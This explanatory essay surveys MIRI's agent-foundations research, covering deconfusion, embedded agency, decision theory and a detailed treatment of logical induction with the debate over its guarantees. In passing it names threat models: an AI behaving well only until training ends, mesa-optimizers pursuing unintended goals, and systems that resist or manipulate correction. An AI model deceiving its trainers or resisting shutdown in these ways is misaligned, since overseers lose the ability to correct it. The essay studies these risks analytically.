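# Deconfusion and agent foundations: alignment research that starts from basic concepts

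## What deconfusion and agent foundations are, and why their advocates put them first

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what the people responsible for them want. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to work out what agents, goals, beliefs and optimization are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began most of this work and published its first technical agenda in 2014. Researchers in agent foundations mostly try to prove theorems about idealized reasoners, many of them impossible to run on any computer, while other alignment researchers mostly train neural networks, look inside them and test them for bad behavior. They hope their work will help whoever builds very capable AI think about it more clearly.

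MIRI's word for this aim is deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), then the institute's executive director, explained in a blog post about MIRI's plans that people have become deconfused about a subject when they can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old, or a first-rate mathematician in 1700, could ask how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that eight equals zero. In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor resolved this by defining two collections as the same size if you can pair off their members one to one. If you add eight new items to the counting numbers and shift every old number along by eight places, the pairing works, so the size has not changed. Subtraction has no such fixed answer for infinite sizes, so the step that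 seemed to prove eight equals zero is not allowed. Soares could reason soundly about infinity at twenty without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because one person's deconfusion can be passed on to others and he had learned Cantor's concepts.

Deconfusion also need not produce a tool. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers had no practical use for MIRI's theories, and that the theories were never meant to have one. He was excited that people could write down any theory at all, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He admitted that outsiders therefore have to judge the work mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations. His best evidence that deconfusion matters in this field is historical. He recalled that in 1998, people who discussed the dangers of AI would get stuck on whether intelligence was an incoherent concept, or say that someone could always unplug the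 machine. In his account, machine learning scientists began to take the subject seriously only after its proponents had cleared up these confusions. That may be right, though AI also became far more capable over the same years, which would have drawn their attention anyway.

### Agents, utility functions and gradient descent

An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions because of what they will bring about. A chess program is an agent within its game, and a person is one most of the time. Theorists usually describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent weights each number by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest expected value. For example, someone might rate a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a walk with one at 8 whether or not it rains, and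 a soaking at 0. With a 30 percent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and taking it has one of 8, so that person takes it.

Few modern AI systems run on a utility function that somebody wrote down. Developers start from a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and set the weights by gradient descent. They run the network on examples, measure the error in its output, calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, make those changes, and repeat many times. Developers choose the error measure, but they do not choose what the trained network does internally to score well, and this is hard to work out from the weights.

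### From the 2014 agenda to embedded agency

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's first agenda for aligning future AI systems smarter than any person. Most of it concerns what they called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), a principled account of how an AI system should reason and decide so that it dependably pursues whatever goals it has, even in situations its programmers never imagined. They also wanted ways to specify good goals and to make systems corrigible, meaning that a system accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible without resisting or manipulating them.

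Soares and Fallenstein argued that building a system and testing it is not enough, citing an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. Bird and Layzell ran a genetic algorithm, a search program modeled on natural selection, to find a circuit that oscillates. The algorithm found one that used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. If a simple search can find solutions its designers did not consider, a system smarter than its designers will do so more often, so good behavior in tests and a gut feeling are poor grounds for trusting it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding both of what problem the system solves and of why this particular system should solve it. Nobody can work out why a system succeeds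 before it exists, but work on stating the problem could start at once.

Advocates of HRAD took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a mechanical calculation proceeds by necessary steps and in chess no move follows necessarily from the position. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described an ideal player that lays out the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the endings. No computer can build the whole tree, but Shannon's description gives programmers something for their shortcuts to approximate and a reason to believe that a given shortcut is good. HRAD was meant to do the same for intelligence in general. The comparison explains why theorists might care about a reasoner nobody can run. But it assumes that general intelligence has an ideal as clean as the one for chess, which has fixed rules and an agreed definition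 of winning, and that assumption is disputed.

Five years later, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, rebuilt the agenda around a single puzzle, how to understand agents that are part of the world they act in. They first describe Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sends button presses in and gets pixels back, he can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. The best existing theory of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, describes a reasoner like Alexei. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it is always bigger than the worlds it reasons about. Emmy, in contrast, is an embedded agent, as is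 every real person and machine. She lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it and made of the same stuff, and has parts that may work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant split embedded agency into four problems, which they regard as intertwined.

Decision theory is the problem of comparing actions when your own choice is part of the world you are reasoning about. For example, suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, so it can work out what it will do. If it will take the ten, the probability of its taking the five is zero, and the usual formula for what would follow from taking the five, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), gives 0/0, which is undefined.

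An agent that relies on proofs does worse. Suppose it searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. Now consider the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If this sentence had a proof, a long enough search would find it and the agent would take the five. The first half would then be true because the agent gets 5, and the second half would be true because logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of the sentence would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, anyone who can prove this about a sentence can prove the sentence itself. The proof therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five dollars.

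Demski and Garrabrant use the case to show that standard accounts of choosing fail on about the simplest choice there is, once the chooser is part of the world it reasons about. Nobody at MIRI expected real machines to pass up money in this way. The standard accounts also have trouble when an agent faces a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself and treats the copy's move as fixed will betray, and so will the copy. Under functional decision theory, which Soares developed with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, so it cooperates with its copy.

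Embedded world-models are the second problem on the list. A world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict how its environment responds to actions. Since Emmy is part of her environment, a complete model of it would include a complete model of her, which would be as big as she is and wouldn't fit inside her head. Textbook learning starts from a list of every way the world might be and crosses off whatever the evidence rules out. Emmy can't store even one full entry on that list. Her list therefore leaves out the true world, so many of the mathematical guarantees no longer hold, and her beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

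Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds or becomes something smarter than itself and wants its goals to survive the change. Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem from the helper's side, asking the reader to imagine trying to optimize a toddler's goals. The toddler may be too inconsistent to have goals in any strict sense, may want things that make no sense given how the world works, and will seem to want almost anything if you ask the right way. People who ask a far more capable AI for help would be in the toddler's position. Robust delegation also includes the problem of corrigibility.

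Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from working toward conflicting goals. For example, a system that builds houses might create a subsystem to design the stairs, and if that subsystem optimizes only the stairs, the house will be worse. Such conflicts can arise by accident. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, which is a program that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. That objective may differ from the one the original search was meant to serve.

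MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) regroups the older research headings. It places two topics from 2014, reasoning about unproved mathematics and learning about a world that contains the learner, under embedded world-models. Error tolerance, value learning and the question of how to trust a smarter successor fall under robust delegation. Decision theory keeps its name, and subsystem alignment is a new heading.

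### Why the concepts would have to come first

The argument for doing this research before other safety work starts from how powerful AI systems may become. Soares wrote that if people build AI systems smarter than themselves, those systems will apply enormous forces of optimization to the world, and the larger the forces, the more precisely researchers have to aim them. A slightly wrong goal that does little damage in a weak system may decide the outcome in a strong one.

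Soares went on to say that present concepts are not that precise. If pressed to say what he meant by "optimization" or "aiming", he said, he would have to tread carefully to avoid talking nonsense. He also gave the example of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the world's best players at chess and Go. They seem safe in one respect however much computing power they get, because they reason about a board and not about the world. But Soares could not say what reasoning about the world requires. It can't require having the correct physics among one's hypotheses, since ancient hunter-gatherers lacked that and reasoned perfectly well. It must have something to do with internal models that represent reality in miniature, but that doesn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts when a chessboard doesn't. If the danger begins when a system starts to reason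 about the world, it matters that nobody can say when that happens.

Someone could build a dangerous system without first clearing up such questions, much as evolution arrived at human intelligence by trial and error, with no concepts at all. The brains it produced pursue aims that were only correlated with having descendants, and people now satisfy those aims with ice cream, video games and birth control. Gradient descent is also trial and error guided by a score, so Soares feared that it could produce a very capable system whose internal aims differ from the measure its developers trained it on. He was right about capability, as developers have since trained systems far more capable than those of 2018 without any settled theory of agents.

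So the clarifying has to be deliberate and done early. Soares expected that some confusions would lift only after others had, which limits how much extra people can speed up the work near the end. Nor can people simply hand the job to an AI. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that you cannot safely delegate the prevention of deception to a system with reasons to deceive you, and that delegating any task requires knowing what the task is. Someone who understands probability theory could ask a machine for better approximations to it, but someone who lacked the theory could ask only for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and would struggle to check the answer.

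If the argument has a weak point, I think it is the assumption that people who are confused about agency must first resolve that confusion directly, with mathematics. They might instead pick up the missing concepts while studying real systems. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) is the most direct recent defense of the mathematical route. Altair wrote that he spends his days reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next. The powerful agents he wants to understand did not exist yet, and he thought they would be too dangerous to create just to run a test. He argued that researchers already know the underlying laws, namely the theory of computation and the learning algorithms, but don't understand what follows from them. Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in much this way in 1936, before general-purpose computers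 existed. One reader replied that a theory of agency can be tested on humans and present-day AI models, and that a theory that explains neither may not explain the systems that matter. The same reader doubted that agency would be as easy to formalize as computation, which may have been a lucky case.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), which MIRI published, illustrates how advocates see the state of alignment research. In its imaginary world, people have airplanes and some rocketry but neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there. Alfonso, a skeptic, suggests adding steering fins or aiming at the spot where the Moon is going to be. Beth can't prove that these ideas would fail, but she replies that nobody knows how to plot any path to the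 Moon, even a simplified one, and that a plan too vague for anyone to find its flaw has roughly no chance of working.

Beth studies how to fire an ideal cannonball, over a perfectly round Earth without air, so that it circles forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to space by cannon, and Beth agrees. She chose cannonballs because the mathematics of cannons already exists, and because anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the question easy. She is alarmed that she can't answer it. The agent with the two bills has the same role in MIRI's research. Beth's institute also works on adding up ever smaller vectors, which readers will recognize as the beginnings of calculus, though Alfonso thinks it is an irrelevant side issue.

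The dialogue shows what kind of work MIRI thought it was doing, but it offers no evidence that AI is in the state of rocketry before Newton. Readers know that Beth is right because they know about orbits, and no one has comparable knowledge of agency. Even the real Moon landings are a mixed precedent. The post *an extended rocket alignment analogy* observes that Newtonian mechanics was useful but far from sufficient, and that many of the other problems were at least as hard. The broader dispute over whether the history of science favors starting with theory comes up again near the end.

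### A case that names no failure

Most safety research starts from a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system would cause harm. For example, a system might work out that it is in training and behave well only until training ends. A researcher who believes this will happen can build a test for the behavior or try to train it away, but if the account is wrong, the effort is largely wasted.

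Agent foundations is threat-agnostic: its expected value does not depend on any one threat model being right. In a 2017 remark quoted in Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022), Soares said MIRI expected its research to be of general use against many of the failures that people had already described and, "plausibly, unknown ones" as well. Much of the argument depends on the unknown ones. If the worst mistake is one that nobody has thought of, a test for a named mistake will miss it, while a better understanding of what the system is doing might catch it. Demski and Garrabrant likewise think that developers who build powerful optimizers while still holding the wrong basic ideas about agency will be in a bad position in ways that no one can list beforehand. They warn readers against linking each puzzle to a specific accident, such as a future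 AI failing because it is bad at imagining alternatives to its own actions.

Trying to reduce confusion in general keeps the research from focusing on the wrong danger, but it also makes the research hard to check. Someone who builds a test for deception can report whether the test caught any, while a theorist working on general confusion has no comparable result to report and can always hope that the benefit will come later.

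The label also covers less than it seems to. The work is about capable systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and it mostly doesn't address people who use an obedient AI to do harm. When Alfonso asks Beth whether she fears that bad people will build spaceplanes, she answers that it makes no difference to a Moon landing who launches the rocket, since nobody can aim one. That is a fair point about which problem comes first, but once someone found a method of aiming, people with bad intentions could use it too. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that human operators with total control over a superintelligent system could pose a moral hazard "of extraordinary proportions", but they largely set the question aside as one for philosophy. Research of this kind doesn't depend on a particular account of how a system's goals go wrong, but it assumes that wrong goals are the main danger.

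Clearer ideas about intelligence may also help people build more intelligent machines. Soares described two possibilities. Insights about alignment might be like interval arithmetic, a method of calculating with upper and lower bounds, which makes a computation more trustworthy but never faster. In that case, he argued, MIRI should publish them all. Or they might be like probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the development of machine learning. Because nobody can tell beforehand which kind of insight is coming, MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new results private by default, which made its work even harder for outsiders to judge.

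### Four claims about what the research is for

Advocates and critics of HRAD talked past each other for years, partly because they had different ideas of how it was supposed to help. Rice and Manheim sorted these ideas into four claims. The right-hand column of the table below adds the kind of evidence that would support each claim.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
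| Incidental usefulness | HRAD research contributes something of value to AI safety | A result that other safety researchers take up |
| Deconfusion | HRAD research makes people less confused about agency, and without that they have no hope of aligning advanced AI | Concepts that change how people state or attack alignment problems, with or without a finished theory |
| Precise specification | Researchers can find a theory of rational agency exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, and alignment depends on it | One capable agent whose designers understand why it acts as it does |
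| Prediction | Researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, and alignment depends on it | Correct forecasts about systems that somebody else built, including opaque neural networks |

Incidental usefulness is the easiest claim to defend. Wei Dai, who devised an earlier decision theory that influenced MIRI's, said that such work helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures, but he left open how it compares with other research. The claim therefore gives funders no reason to prefer HRAD to anything else. According to the other three claims, HRAD is the most important kind of safety research, and aligning smarter-than-human systems is impossible without it. A few useful by-products would not establish these much bolder claims.

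Precise specification and prediction are both stronger versions of the deconfusion claim. Rice and Manheim, following Demski, distinguish them by which AI systems a theory must cover. Precise specification requires a theory that lets us understand and predict, to our satisfaction, how at least one AI system will act. Researchers may pick the design themselves and reject any they cannot understand. Prediction requires a theory that does this for every AI system, including those whose makers used gradient descent and have little idea what goes on inside. Precise specification is far easier to achieve, but it helps only if the people who build advanced AI adopt a design that the theorists understand. Prediction would deal with whatever the AI companies build, but it would need a theory much more powerful than any now available. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had made the prediction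 claim, although some critics wrote as if MIRI had.

Both claims need a precise theory, meaning one that other theories can be built on. Economics is precise in this sense to the extent that economists can use individual preferences to explain trade, trade to explain whole markets, and markets to explain inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like a good analogy, which helps with the case at hand but can't support further theories. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expects that MIRI's theories will always be imprecise. He thinks this defeats the plain deconfusion claim too, because there are too many steps between a vague insight and a safe machine. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suspects that good reasoning is messy in its details, in which case there may be no elegant theory to find. Daniel Dewey, who assessed the research for the funder Open Philanthropy,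 doubted that even an exact theory would be useful in a practical system.

At least one researcher outside MIRI, John Wentworth, has defended the "for all" version. He thinks the prediction claim is true and is enough by itself to make HRAD the top priority in alignment. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. Statistical mechanics adds no laws to quantum mechanics, and in principle a physicist could do without it, but a physicist who had only the laws for single particles could in practice predict very little of interest.

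## Logical induction: probabilities for unproved mathematics

Logical induction is a way to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Nate Soares included it in his list of the conceptual progress MIRI had made by 2018. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines what good probabilities of this kind would be and proves that a computer program can produce them. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted, recalled that the institute was so excited that it tried "paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although the work involved "no practical engineering at all". She thought MIRI's efforts would look mostly inane to anyone without the concept of deconfusion. Logical induction is a fair test of the four claims because it is finished mathematics that its makers valued highly.

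### Uncertainty that only thinking can remove

Suppose you know exactly which program a computer is running, but not what it will print. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, thinking won't tell you how the coin landed. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, you already have all the information you need, and you are unsure only because you haven't done the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues call this second kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty.

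Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics that can be settled by proof. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let S be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose S is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies S, because logicians count any "if" statement with a true conclusion as true. So anyone who obeys the law must be at least as sure of S as of 1 + 1 = 2. If S is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and S must have probability zero. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability therefore knows every digit of pi, along with every other logical consequence of its beliefs. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem as early as 1950.

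Mathematicians don't know everything that follows from their axioms, but they still hold sensible opinions about open questions. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and wanted to know how much more confident they should be. Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for updating on evidence, gives no answer, because an ideal Bayesian would already have known whether the conjecture followed from the axioms.

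MIRI was interested in this question as much for machines as for mathematics, because an embedded agent has to predict programs it has no time to run, sometimes including its own program. The agent that chose between five and ten dollars could use only what it had proved, and it needed some way to treat an unproved sentence as likely or unlikely.

Earlier researchers had mostly listed properties that a good answer should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these, some of which conflict. Abram Demski had also published an algorithm in 2012 whose probabilities become consistent if it runs forever. A simple algorithm can do this by giving every sentence probability zero, searching through all possible proofs, and changing a sentence's probability to one when it finds a proof. Assigning reasonable probabilities before a proof is found is much harder.

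### A market that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 70 percent has to buy or sell shares in it at 70 cents. The reasoner posts new prices every day, while a theorem prover, which they call a deductive process, slowly publishes theorems. For example, on day n it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.

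Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, defended the laws of probability by showing that people who break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose them money. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can offer such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited the bookmakers' computing time. In their market, a trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders each day, and it counts as efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

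They also had to define what it means to beat the market when many sentences remain undecided. Call a world any assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that respects the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if it makes every theorem published so far true. A trader's net worth in a world W is its cash plus the value its shares would have if W were the real one:

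net worth on day n in W = cash + Σ (shares held in φ) × (1 if φ is true in W, otherwise 0)

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above, so that it risks a limited loss for an unlimited gain. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, condenses the criterion to a requirement that no efficient strategy have "finite risk tolerance" and unlimited profits.

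Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover needs ten days to publish the theorem, the trader has at most five dollars at risk. After that, the trader makes 50 cents on every share, forever, so the market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences must be true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader who buys one share of each pays 50 cents for shares worth at least a dollar.

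The digits of pi show how the criterion produces a probability strictly between zero and one. Suppose the market charges 5 cents for each sentence of the form "this far-off digit of pi is a 7", where the digits are too remote for any efficient trader to calculate in time. A trader buys 1,000 of them for 50 dollars. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader collects about 100 dollars once the prover has worked them out. By repeating this with each following thousand digits, the trader can increase its winnings without limit while risking only about 50 dollars, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at 5 cents. If the price were stuck at 15 cents, a trader could sell 1,000 shares for 150 dollars and later pay out about 100. Prices must therefore approach 10 cents, and each must stay near there until the prover reaches that digit and the price goes to zero or one dollar.

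This assumes that no efficient method can pick out far-off digits that are more likely than the rest to be 7s. If someone wrote a program that could, it would make money by buying at 10 cents, and the prices would have to reflect its method too.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

It isn't obvious that any market can meet the criterion, mainly because each day's trades depend on that day's prices, and the prices have to account for the trades. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false otherwise, so they should sell it. If a trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it will trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither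 at some price in between.

Each day, the algorithm begins by merging many traders into one. It draws them from a list of all efficient traders, made by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit and cutting the program off when its time runs out. On day n it uses the first n entries. It copies each trader with budgets of one dollar, two dollars, three dollars and so on, and shrinks any order that could push a copy past its budget in some plausible world. It gives the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars the weight 2^(−k−b), then adds the weighted orders together to form a supertrader that can never lose more than two dollars. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader would exploit it too, because its share of that trader's winnings would grow without limit while the other traders could cost it at most two dollars.

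The algorithm then looks for prices at which the supertrader gains almost nothing. To show that such prices exist, take a rule that raises the price of every sentence the supertrader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping every price between zero and one dollar. Since the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the supertrader buys only at a full dollar and sells only at zero, and neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm doesn't compute this list exactly, but tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the supertrader would gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

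Those daily limits, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, never add up to more than a dollar, so the supertrader cannot exploit the market. It follows that no efficient trader can either. This proves that a logical inductor exists for any theorem prover.

The algorithm's running time is not fixed, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions, which Garrabrant and colleagues left open. Each day's work is finite but enormous. To test a single list of prices by brute force, the program may have to check every combination of true and false for the sentences in the day's orders, and 100 sentences have about 10^30 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues called the running time "abysmal" and never intended the algorithm for practical use. They compared it to Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction inside AIXI. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but many practical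 methods share its idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones.

### What a logical inductor gets right

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have two properties: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They proved that ten more of the seventeen properties on their list follow from these two. The proofs usually describe a trader who could exploit the algorithm if the property in question failed.

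Every price converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between a higher and a lower level forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices form a consistent set of probabilities. Every theorem has a limiting price of one and every refutable sentence has a limiting price of zero. If two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other is true" is the sum of their limiting prices. A sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between zero and one.

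Demski's algorithm already had some of these properties, which concern the limit. The new results concern what happens before a proof arrives. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, and no general proof covers all inputs. The prover can confirm each case only by running the program to the end. A logical inductor's price for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" nevertheless gets close to one by day n, however far off the confirmation is. The prices of the three possible outputs also come to add up to about one, long before anyone could know which output is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the others.

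Calibration means that sentences assigned a probability near 80 percent turn out true about 80 percent of the time. The guarantee holds when the proportion of true sentences converges, which it may not. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in which the first sentence stands alone, the next ten are all true or all false together, then the next hundred, and so on, with each group's truth depending on an unpredictable digit of pi. A good reasoner would assign every sentence a probability of 50 percent. Yet after a group of a thousand true sentences, its estimates would look far too low, and if the next ten thousand were false, they would look far too high.

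Other theorems concern an inductor's prices for statements about its own prices. Suppose each sentence in a series asserts that its own price on a certain day will be below 80 cents. The prices approach 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which ones will fall below it. A logical inductor also has a form of trust in its later beliefs. Roughly, supposing it will later price a sentence above 95 cents, its present estimate for that sentence is at least 95 cents. MIRI wanted this property because an agent that builds a smarter successor needs some grounds for relying on the successor's conclusions, and Gödel's work rules out strong forms of self-trust for a system that accepts only what it can prove. Logical induction shows that a reasoner who works with probabilities can have such grounds without running into the usual paradoxes.

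Logical induction lacks some of what MIRI wanted. A logical inductor can't choose how to allocate its computing time among questions, so nobody can direct it to concentrate on one conjecture. It also has no guaranteed answer to questions about what would follow if something false were true. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, a mathematician could sensibly explain what its failure would imply. In the limit, a logical inductor gives that failure probability zero, and conditional probabilities on an event of probability zero are undefined. The agent with the two bills had the same problem when it considered what would happen if it took the five. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that good decisions depend on such questions, so logical induction, the best theory of belief that MIRI produced, left MIRI's decision problem open.

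### The objection that the guarantees never arrive

A theorem in *Logical Induction* shows how little the criterion requires at any particular time. You can replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, however badly, and it will still be a logical inductor. The paper's example sets every price to zero on day 23. A market could also price everything at zero for its first trillion days and still be a logical inductor.

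The blogger nostalgebraist centered a critical Tumblr essay on this kind of weakness, and defended it in a long exchange below *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a post that linked to the essay. He didn't dispute the proofs, but objected that the criterion establishes only whether a trader can make an infinite profit, not how soon the market closes the gap the trader is exploiting. The algorithm adds traders to its mixture one at a time from an arbitrary list, so on any given day all but finitely many of them have had no effect on the prices. If you care about a certain pattern, you can't tell whether the trader that would enforce it has joined yet.

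He compared two ways to find where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method uses the slope of the curve to get closer at each step, while the other method tests every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both get arbitrarily close in the end, but nobody would say that the second one solves the problem. He also imagined changing the algorithm to stop adding traders after some enormous number. The change would destroy every guarantee in the paper, but no one would see a difference in the output in their lifetime. So he argued that if an algorithm of this sort ever worked well in practice, it would be for reasons that the criterion doesn't capture.

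Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who had applied similar ideas to forecasting, answered that half of theoretical computer science is about long-run results. She saw logical induction as an existence proof that a reasoner can have all these properties together. She also thought it unreasonable to ask for one deadline that covers every pattern. Two hypotheses that first disagree on day one million look identical until then, and people take longer to notice complicated patterns than simple ones. The list of traders needn't be arbitrary, since one could put short programs first, much as Solomonoff induction favors simple hypotheses.

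Another participant in the exchange objected to this comparison with ordinary long-run results. People can try to improve an algorithm whose running time is slow but known, whereas no program can compute how long to wait until a logical inductor's price for a sentence is within a chosen distance of its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues had proved a version of this. If such a program existed, you could use it to decide whether any sentence is provable. You would search for a proof while watching the price, and if the price were still too low after the computed wait, no proof could exist. But no program can decide this for every sentence, so no program can compute the waiting times.

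A more promising reply was to ask how much the mistakes can cost, rather than when they will end. One commenter pointed out that the algorithm limits how much any trader can win, and that the limit depends on the trader's starting money. In the proof, the supertrader never gains more than one dollar, and the other traders never cost it more than two, so the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars in total. In the pi example, a trader with one dollar can buy 20 shares at 5 cents and make about a dollar each round. If it is first on the list, it can win at most 12 dollars, so the price has to improve after about a dozen rounds. If it is hundredth, the limit is about 8 × 10^30 dollars, and the market could underprice sevens for about that many rounds. Each round also has to wait until the prover has reached the digits.

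These numbers support both sides. Kosoy is right that the algorithm has a finite guarantee and that a sensible ordering makes it far stronger. But nearly all of that strength comes from the ordering, which the criterion doesn't specify, and this was nostalgebraist's complaint. By the end they largely agreed. Kosoy accepted that the property of never losing an unlimited amount is too weak on its own, and called it a necessary step towards stronger ones. Nostalgebraist allowed that ideas from the construction, such as the supertrader, might lead to good algorithms.

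### What people have done with it since

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues suggested writing a collection of very fast traders for a narrow subject, using gradient descent to find roughly stable prices, and checking whether the result respected logical patterns. They said this remained to be tested. They also hoped that economists and game theorists would use logical inductors in place of ideal reasoners who know every consequence of their beliefs.

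The work that followed has been mostly theory. One of the commenters who defended the criterion against nostalgebraist used logical induction in his own research, but thought a practical algorithm was unlikely to look much like a logical inductor, partly because stable prices are hard to find. Mathematicians were still citing the paper ten years after it appeared. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, presents logical induction as one answer to a problem about programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other side will, so it treats a claim it has almost proved the same as one it has no hope of proving. Prices would give it degrees of confidence in between. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), a theory paper on ideal prediction, also cites the result. Papers from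 2025 and 2026 show no clear sign of logical induction in machine learning, though a use under another name would be easy to miss.

This record modestly supports the incidental usefulness claim. Other researchers took up the result, but they were theorists much like the ones who produced it, and it seems to have been of little use to people who train or test neural networks.

The deconfusion claim is the best supported. Before 2016, researchers who wanted to reason about unproved mathematics had a list of desired properties, some of them incompatible. Logical induction supplied a single condition that implies most of those properties, and an algorithm that meets it. Soares wrote in 2018 that logical inductors give at least a clue, though not a full answer, about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics. This is a gain in clarity about belief. But the claim also asserts that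 nobody can align advanced AI without such gains, and nothing in the history of logical induction shows that. No one has yet pointed to an alignment problem that became solvable, or even noticeably easier to state, because of logical induction.

Logical induction would supply one part of a precisely specified agent, its beliefs. It is exactly defined and, unlike AIXI, can run on a computer in principle. But it does not make decisions, and its guarantees give no usable bound on when they will take effect.

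Logical induction lends no support to the prediction claim. Changing a system's beliefs on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the logical induction criterion, so no finite record of a neural network's beliefs could confirm that the network meets the criterion or rule it out. A researcher therefore couldn't use such a record to show that a large network is roughly a logical inductor and then apply the theorems to it.

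## How a funder judged the research, and how MIRI judged it later

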